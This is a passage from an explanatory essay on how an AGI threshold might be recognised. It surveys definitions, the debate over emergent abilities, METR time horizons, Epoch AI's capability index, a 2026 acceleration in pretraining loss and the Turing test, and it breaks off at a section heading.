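# How a qualitative threshold such as AGI could be recognised, and whether any test can reveal it

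## What a threshold in AI capability is, and what it would mean to recognise one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. Several large AI companies aim to build one. Many people expect its arrival to be a threshold, a point past which AI, or the world around it, differs in kind and not only in degree. Well-informed people looking at the same systems disagree about whether AI has already crossed this threshold, even though such a change ought to be easy to notice.

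In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president spoke of an "AGI era", the journalist George Musser collected differing views on whether AGI had arrived in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict the next word of a text and can handle an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, thinks current systems fall short because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the whole internet first. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

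Walsh's remark is a prediction that somebody could check. Agüera y Arcas and Bach have a different kind of disagreement. Both accept that language models take on an open-ended range of tasks and that they needed an enormous amount of text to get there, but they differ over which of these facts matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier dispute. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, people largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted.

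### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in almost any industrial or military operation. They had to be able to do work such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also expected AI systems to develop through odd and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", and so already doubted that there would be a moment when machines equalled people.

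The term's wider use has a separate origin, which Ben Goertzel describes in a 2011 post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which seemed too provocative. Goertzel asked friends for another title, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later, somebody pointed out Gubrud's earlier use of the term. Goertzel liked the echo of "general intelligence" in psychology, but admitted that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

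Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that people used the term AGI to express frustration with single-purpose projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The name of a research ambition doesn't need a precise definition. The imprecision became a problem when contracts, regulations and headlines came to depend on whether a particular system qualified as AGI.

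### A jump, a convention, or a change in consequences

"Threshold" covers at least three different things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Water in a freezer cools gradually and then turns to ice, which is a real discontinuity. A person with no thermometer and no definition of "frozen" will notice the change, and anyone can confirm by measuring before and after it that the water's properties jumped. If AI capability behaves like this, the evidence of a threshold is in the data about the systems.

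Legal adulthood, by contrast, is a line drawn by convention on a smooth scale. People don't change abruptly when they turn eighteen, so examining a teenager can't establish whether they are legally an adult. That requires a birth certificate and the statute. A dispute about such a line is about where to put it. Goertzel appears to see AGI this way, telling Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" on a scale that continues well past us.

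If a river rises a centimetre an hour against a levee, the last centimetre is just like the ones before it, but it floods the town. Someone measuring only the water would see no break, because the threshold depends on the height of the levee. An AI capability could likewise improve at an even pace and still reach a point where its consequences change, for instance where employing a system becomes cheaper than employing a person. One definition of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such a point, where systems can automate all or nearly all of AI research and so speed up the development of their successors.

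These meanings are easily confused. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news offers a comparison with climate change. The climate has several regional tipping points, and scientists cannot say exactly where they lie, but popular debate often treats 1.5 degrees of warming, a round number that governments agreed on, as the point where runaway change begins. A pass mark on an AI test can be mistaken for a threshold in the same way. Someone who declares AGI because a system scored above a chosen number still has to show that something changes at that number.

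### Behaviour, workings, effects

What one should look at also depends on the definition of AGI, and the definitions in circulation fall roughly into three groups.

Most of the influential definitions of AGI concern behaviour. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted in *AGI*, a short guide from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses an economic measure, but it still concerns what the systems can do. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also focuses on behaviour, grading systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led that work, told Scientific American that the team deliberately considered what an AI can do and not how it does it.

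Other definitions depend on how a system works internally. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define "true intelligence" by six features of a system's internal organisation, including a fused representation of the different senses, built-in directives, knowledge structures that the system builds and revises for itself, and a layer that coordinates specialised parts. They acknowledge that they have no independent measure of the sixth feature, interconnectedness. They also distinguish human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking in the way people do. A system could have either without the other. On a definition like theirs, flawless answers would not show that a system is truly intelligent, and somebody would have to inspect its architecture.

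Some definitions set the threshold by an AI's effect on the world, regardless of its test performance or architecture. METR lists two: AI that generates $100 billion in profits, and AI that brings world economic growth to 10%. A related idea is "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system might meet such a standard while lacking many human abilities, and a very capable system would fail it if nobody put it to use.

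The grouping is rough. Gubrud's definition combines all three, since it includes brain-like complexity, general reasoning and usefulness in war and industry. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions into four families (breadth of tasks, transfer between tasks, lists of abilities, and a single unifying mechanism) and finds each incomplete on its own.

The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones took one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the performance-based definitions, but not under DeepMind's levels, a battery modelled on human intelligence testing, or a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions could not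 settle the question without data on how far AI had replaced labour. The individual verdicts deserve little weight, because one author did all the scoring and AI has advanced considerably since. The disagreement among them is more interesting. Aguilera Briones argues that the definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about capability will not necessarily bring their users to agree.

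That seems right for systems in the middle of the range. It is less obvious at the far end, where a sufficiently capable and widely used system might meet nearly every definition, so the choice between them would matter little.

Some critics would reject even that. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and refers to no particular imminent technology, and that people define it to suit their own economic arrangements. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. If she is right, there will never be an AGI to recognise, but particular abilities could still improve suddenly and their consequences could still change abruptly.

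### Vagueness, and the drive to the Bay Area

If everyone adopted the charter's definition, the ambiguity would be gone, but the term would still be vague, meaning that it has clear cases on both sides and no sharp border between them. "Bald" is the standard example, because no particular hair makes the difference. A pocket calculator plainly does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a system that did every paid job better than the people now doing it plainly would. For systems in between, somebody has to decide whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages. Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised similar questions about OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. DeepMind's levels look more exact, but they do not specify which tasks to use,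 or how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree more about where the region begins as they get closer to it. In Los Angeles, the passengers have no reason to argue about the border, because they are outside the region on any reasonable map and heading the right way. An hour from San Francisco, they may disagree about whether they have arrived, even though they all know from the road signs where they are.

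Loud disagreement about whether AGI exists is poor evidence that it is far off, because we would expect people to disagree near a vague threshold. It is not strong evidence that AGI is near either, since companies with something to sell and critics with reason to distrust them could disagree just as loudly if it were far off.

A vague threshold can be impossible to date but still possible to recognise eventually. Travellers standing in the middle of San Francisco know they have arrived, even if none of them can name the minute they entered the city. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point about dating in 2024, when he predicted that people would not agree on the month or even the year. Anyone who needs an exact date can choose a precise cutoff, such as the county line in the San Francisco example, but that cutoff will be a convention.

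### How a test can mislead

A test for AGI gives a false positive when it passes a system that is not AGI, and a false negative when it fails one that is. Whether a result counts as an error depends on how AGI is defined. If a machine outperforms people at everything, but by means quite unlike ours, passing it is correct under the charter's definition and a false positive under one that requires human-like workings.

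If the test is made harder, so that a single childish mistake disqualifies a system, few narrow systems will pass, but a general one might easily fail. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that AGI already exists, a case Johnson summarised for the university. They point out that no individual human can do every cognitive task, and that people also have false memories and biases.

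Both errors involve construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, measures weight well but fitness badly. School and professional exams have some validity for people because, as psychologists have long observed, those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. An examiner can therefore use a few hours of questions to learn about many abilities the exam doesn't test. Whether a single underlying ability explains this pattern is a long-standing dispute. Examiners can't assume that machines show the same pattern. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine may be unable to do the things a person with the same score could do.

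Subasioglu and Subasioglu add a reason the score is hard to interpret. A system may fail because it lacks the ability or because its training didn't cover the material, and it may succeed because it has the ability or because the answers were in its training text. A tester can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. They regard this as a flaw in any measurement of what a system can currently do. That may be too strong, since a tester can try to write problems unlike anything in the training text, but the criticism does apply to most familiar exams.

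A more basic obstacle for AGI is that people must agree on what it is before they can establish that a test measures it. Rebecca Johnson objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the September claims against. Narrower qualities, such as skill at chess or at translating contracts, do not have this problem.

### Recognition lag, and two views of the evidence

Even a good test takes time to persuade people. Recognition lag is the time between when a threshold is crossed and when enough people accept that it was. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in effect predicted such a lag when he suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about the time of Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the remark as a historical claim, not a measurement, and compares it with dating the smartphone era to the first smartphone, which lacked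 many features of today's phones. People looking back have an advantage because they can also use what happened next as evidence.

But nobody can measure the lag while it lasts, because people would first have to agree on when the threshold was crossed. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. The lag has already lasted three years if they were right, and has not started if Bach is right.

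The lag between crossing a threshold and recognising it should vary in length and harm with the kind of threshold. If the threshold is a convention with an agreed measurement, there is almost no lag. If it is a jump in capability, the lag lasts until someone has enough data from beyond the jump. The lag is most dangerous when the threshold marks a change in consequences, because the most convincing evidence that it has been crossed is the resulting harm.

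There are broadly two views about what could shorten it. One is that a single test can reveal the threshold, if it is the right test. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is often read this way. So is the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Such a test would give a quick result that others could reproduce, but its defenders have to find a task that a general system can do and a narrow one cannot fake.

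Others think only a broader body of evidence can show that AGI has been reached. Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Chen and colleagues also reject a single decisive test, but they conclude that AGI is here, while Walsh doubts it. The AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no empirical test is generally accepted, and that the September announcements specified no definition, test or threshold. Before the results come in, those who prefer broader evidence therefore need a rule for combining it, or each side will weigh the results to suit itself.

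## Whether capability jumps, and whether a jump would show in the data

If AGI arrives abruptly, as ice does when water freezes, a plot of AI capability should show a jump. Researchers have plotted capability across models of increasing size and across the best available models over time. Both kinds of plot have shown apparent jumps, which have led to arguments about whether the systems themselves had changed abruptly or only their scores had.

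### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One example is arithmetic. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in a range of sizes, and the smaller versions scored close to zero on short sums, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). If abilities generally arrive like this, a company could train a somewhat larger model that has an ability nobody had thought to test for.

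Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models had improved smoothly and that the scoring rule had produced the jump. A language model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Suppose an answer takes 10 tokens, the examiner gives credit only if all of them are correct, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p^10, and for a 100-token answer it is p^100.

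| Accuracy per token | Whole answer, 10 tokens | Whole answer, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a model's per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.99, its score on the 10-token answers climbs from 0.11 to 0.90. On the 100-token answers, an examiner would see almost no correct answers until per-token accuracy reached 0.95, and then a sharp rise.

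Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. With larger sets of questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

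The table treats errors as independent, but in a real calculation one wrong carry spoils the digits that follow. The more serious limitation is that a harsh score is sometimes the right one. Wei replied to such criticism that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good case that the underlying ability did not change abruptly, as water does when it freezes in the first section's example. Gradual improvement may still have crossed a practical threshold, like the river going over the levee, because a program that gets nine answers in ten right has uses that a program with one in ten does not.

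### Abrupt changes inside a network

Some changes are harder to explain by the choice of score. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, the kind a clock uses, and held back part of each table. In their best-known example, the network learned the entries it was shown in fewer than a thousand training steps. It kept failing on the held-back entries long after that, and mastered them only after close to a million steps. The researchers named this delayed and rather sudden learning grokking.

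In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed the inside of a similar network, which had learned to add using trigonometric identities. They worked out how to measure how far this mechanism had developed at each step, and found that it grew gradually, well before the score on held-back entries moved. The late jump came when the network lost the answers it had memorised. Nobody could have predicted this abrupt change in behaviour from the test scores alone, but someone who knew what to look for inside the network could have seen it coming.

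A second example comes from full language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Toby Walsh" has already appeared, induction heads raise the probability of "Walsh" after the next "Toby". The researchers found that these components form within a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and its overall error curve has a visible bump. This is a real transition in how the model works, but small models go through it too, so it is a poor candidate for the line between ordinary AI and AGI.

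The evidence closest to Wei's original claim comes from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), who compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including school mathematics and a broad knowledge exam, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. Du and colleagues still found this turning point when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

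Later work has made the two positions look less opposed. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model many times, changing only the random starting values. Near an apparent breakthrough, the runs split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose smoothly. A laboratory that trains only one expensive model of each size can therefore see a sudden jump even when the odds of success rise gradually. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) objected to the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, they argued, it means that a system has acquired a new and simpler internal organisation, which a surprising test score does not establish.

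I think harsh scoring explains many of the reported jumps in capability, but some transitions are real. Neither fact lets us predict when the next one will happen.

AGI concerns a broad range of abilities, so a jump in one doesn't imply a jump in the whole. If a hundred abilities each appear abruptly but at different times, their average rises gradually. A smooth overall curve therefore doesn't rule out jumps in particular abilities.

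### METR's time horizon

Tracking capability over time requires a measure that stays usable while models change a great deal, and most tests don't last that long. METR therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

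The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a system can work unattended. Systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A system may also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

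Readers can also ask for the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Setting the probability to 0.8 puts the 80% horizon 1.386/β doublings below the 50% one. With a steepness of 0.6, for illustration, that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five. If the steepness fell to 0.4, the factor would be eleven, although the 50% horizon had not moved. METR finds that the two trends have been very similar over the years. Some readers of its early 2026 estimates thought the 50% horizon had begun to pull ahead, which would matter to anyone hoping to name a threshold in hours: a model could reach the headline figure well before it became dependable at that length.

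From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR noted at the time that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, reports that later models confirmed the speed-up, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. For that update, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

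Reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including attempts in which the human failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every three and a half months, that factor is about four months of progress. Even if everyone agreed that AGI begins at a horizon of, say, one month, the estimated date of crossing it could be wrong by that much.

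Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated task difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found a different problem. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The best models were passing through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the early speed-up may be an artefact of METR's scale. That can't account for the fast pace since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises almost in step with the scale above 30 minutes.

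### How long a break takes to show

The 2024 speed-up took two years to confirm partly because a new trend takes time to stand out from the noise, not only because analysis was slow. Suppose the doubling time of models' horizon drops from seven months to four. The old trend gains 1/7 of a doubling a month and the new one gains 1/4, so the gap between them grows by 0.107 doublings a month. Suppose also that differences between models and noisy measurement scatter individual results around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. A single new model stands out from the old trend by two standard deviations when the gap reaches one doubling, which takes 1/0.107, or about nine months. By then the new models' horizon is already twice what the old trend predicts.

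If a new model came out every month, combining the evidence from all of them would shorten the wait to six months. This assumes the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when to look for the change. An analyst who watches many measures for a break at any date will find a few by chance, and so should set the threshold above two standard deviations. At three standard deviations, a single model takes about 14 months to stand out.

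A sudden jump in capability is far easier to detect than a gradual acceleration. If capability rose by three doublings overnight, testing the next model would be enough to show it. A gradual acceleration departs least from the earlier trend early on, when a warning would be most useful.

The test may also reach the limit of what it can measure before a jump shows. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That was nine months after GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and nine months is about how long it takes for one model to stand out in the example. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to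 measure".

### Epoch AI's combined index

Combining many tests can get around the ceiling of any single one. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results, so old, easy tests can link early models to recent ones that were tested only on hard tests.

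Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models that were left out of the fit. On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and a mathematics index), the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies had trained their models hardest on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be narrower than the ECI indicates.

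In data that Epoch AI collected up to September 2026, ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line began nearly 5 points above the old one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Nobody could have been sure of the jump immediately, because OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, inside the range of roughly 127 to 138 that Epoch's fit of the old trend gives for that date. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139, and was the first record-setting model clearly outside the range. Even this fairly large jump therefore took three months to detect, and that delay is an underestimate, because Epoch fitted the old trend with models that came out after o1, which an observer at the time would not have had.

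The break looks different again when the companies are considered separately. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept their earlier pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. The leading edge of the field followed whichever company was ahead, so it did not speed up twice over when each company sped up once.

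The cause of Anthropic's change is disputed. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimated that the company's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. That explanation would matter most for a threshold, because it would mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development. nostalgebraist instead proposes that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the same data and found that a jump with the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. The choice of index matters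 too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that does not depend on test questions: pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems do draws on a single underlying process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that the industry should track how well models do this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave three successive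 tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

Pachocki's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17%. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the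 trend.

That ratio partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated improvements all at once, in which case the steep line would show OpenAI catching up. Anthropic's figures, released on December 4, give the idea some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

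The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and consists entirely of code, so a company that put more code into its training text could lower this loss without improving its models as much elsewhere. The improvement is probably real, given its size and the strength of the later models, but the figure of seven is much less certain.

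If loss tracked general capability closely, the other curves should also have bent in early 2026. Techkoll reports METR's finding that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own did. In Epoch's data, the record in June 2026 was 162.5, almost exactly on the line that had held since 2024. Earlier, capability had risen without a matching change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point for Anthropic, that loss does not depend on this later stage. An observer would therefore have needed both measures to see the 2024 break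 in the index and the 2026 break in loss.

METR researchers hypothesise that loss and benchmark scores can diverge because models also differ in how well they use additional output, the long working that reasoning models write before they answer. Benchmarks usually let models write as much as they like, so a company could raise its scores by improving this skill while loss stays flat, or improve loss for a time without a matching bend in the scores. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress loss leaves out. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. This limits what one can conclude from Du's turning points, because equal loss meant roughly equal ability among the models Du studied but no longer does with today's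 later training. The loss at which an ability appears would therefore soon change.

### A change of pace and a change in kind

When loss falls faster, it is still changing smoothly, so the acceleration is not itself a qualitative threshold, though it may bring one sooner. To get from the loss curve to a claim about AGI, somebody would need to know which abilities appear at which loss, and no one knows this. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The acceleration is a good reason to expect surprises earlier, but nobody can infer from it what they will be or whether one of them will be a difference in kind.

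Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that the size of any of these breaks is meaningful. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but we have no reason to think that ten points on Epoch's index, or one doubling of METR's horizon, is the same amount of capability everywhere on its scale. Stretching one part of the axis turns a steady climb into an acceleration. The scoring dispute was an early example of this problem, and Fithian's flat stretch is another.

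The objection applies to talk of "big leaps" and "small steps", but not to every kind of break. If progress changes pace on a particular day, any smooth stretching of the axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But analysts can't measure a slope on a single day. They fit lines through models released over months or years, and over that period a gradual stretching of the axis can look just like a real change of pace.

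People can also experience a threshold that doesn't appear in the curves. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described two models from the previous weeks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as an inflection point. Willison wrote that they were only incrementally better, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder programming problems became solvable. Both models were slightly below the trend on Epoch's index, where Opus 4.5 scored 150 against a trend of 154 and GPT-5.2 scored 153 against a trend of 155.

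## The Turing test and what passing one test can show

Trend lines show how fast AI improves, but they don't show whether a particular system has reached a threshold such as AGI. A single decisive test would, and the oldest candidate is Alan Turing's imitation game.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typewritten messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. In most later versions, a person and a machine both claim to be human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

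Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with this game to avoid an argument about words. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. The game has a result that anyone can count. Typed messages hide the witness's looks and voice but let the interrogator ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the answer to a sum, and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, then takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, but a machine that gave it instantly would have revealed that it was a machine.

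Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and so do badly at the imitation game. He thought this mattered little if some machine did play well. In the terms of the first section, he accepted false negatives as long as false positives were rare. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test itself, since a tester can choose a longer conversation or a stricter pass mark.

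### The case for one decisive test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the test in a 1985 chapter, "Can Machines Think?". *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary for a mailing list of AI researchers, reports that Dennett believed Turing had designed the test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", hard enough to satisfy the strictest sceptic.

Dennett's argument rests on how much ordinary conversation requires. The book blog stevereads (2010) lists experience of the world, humour and a grasp of the context behind a question, along with much else that people do too easily to notice. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". Here "they" refers to the group, but if "feared" replaces "advocated", it refers to the committee, although the grammar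 is the same. A reader has to know something about committees and demonstrations to see this. Since the interrogator can ask thousands of such questions on any subject, and the machine's builders can't know which ones are coming, Dennett concluded that no machine with only narrow abilities could pass the test.

Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that has all of them almost certainly has much more. Dennett added that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few players and a cook, and renting a painting, so his test works only on cities that aren't trying to pass it.

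A test of this kind would also shorten the recognition lag. *Turing's Brainchild* likens it to the net on a basketball hoop, which lets everyone see whether the ball went in. But people could agree that a machine passed and still disagree about whether passing means that it is intelligent.

In 1976, the philosopher James Moor made a more modest claim for the test. He argued that it could provide inductive evidence, which supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his later statement that if a machine passed a rigorous test, there would be "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". New evidence could overturn that inference, such as the discovery that a hidden person had typed the answers.

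Dennett's and Moor's views are more similar than they seem, because neither needs a pass to be a logical proof. They differ over how much doubt should remain after a pass. Dennett thinks there should be hardly any, provided the interrogator uses the freedom to ask about anything. Moor thinks an observer should keep testing and be prepared to change the verdict.

### Block's look-up machine and French's questions

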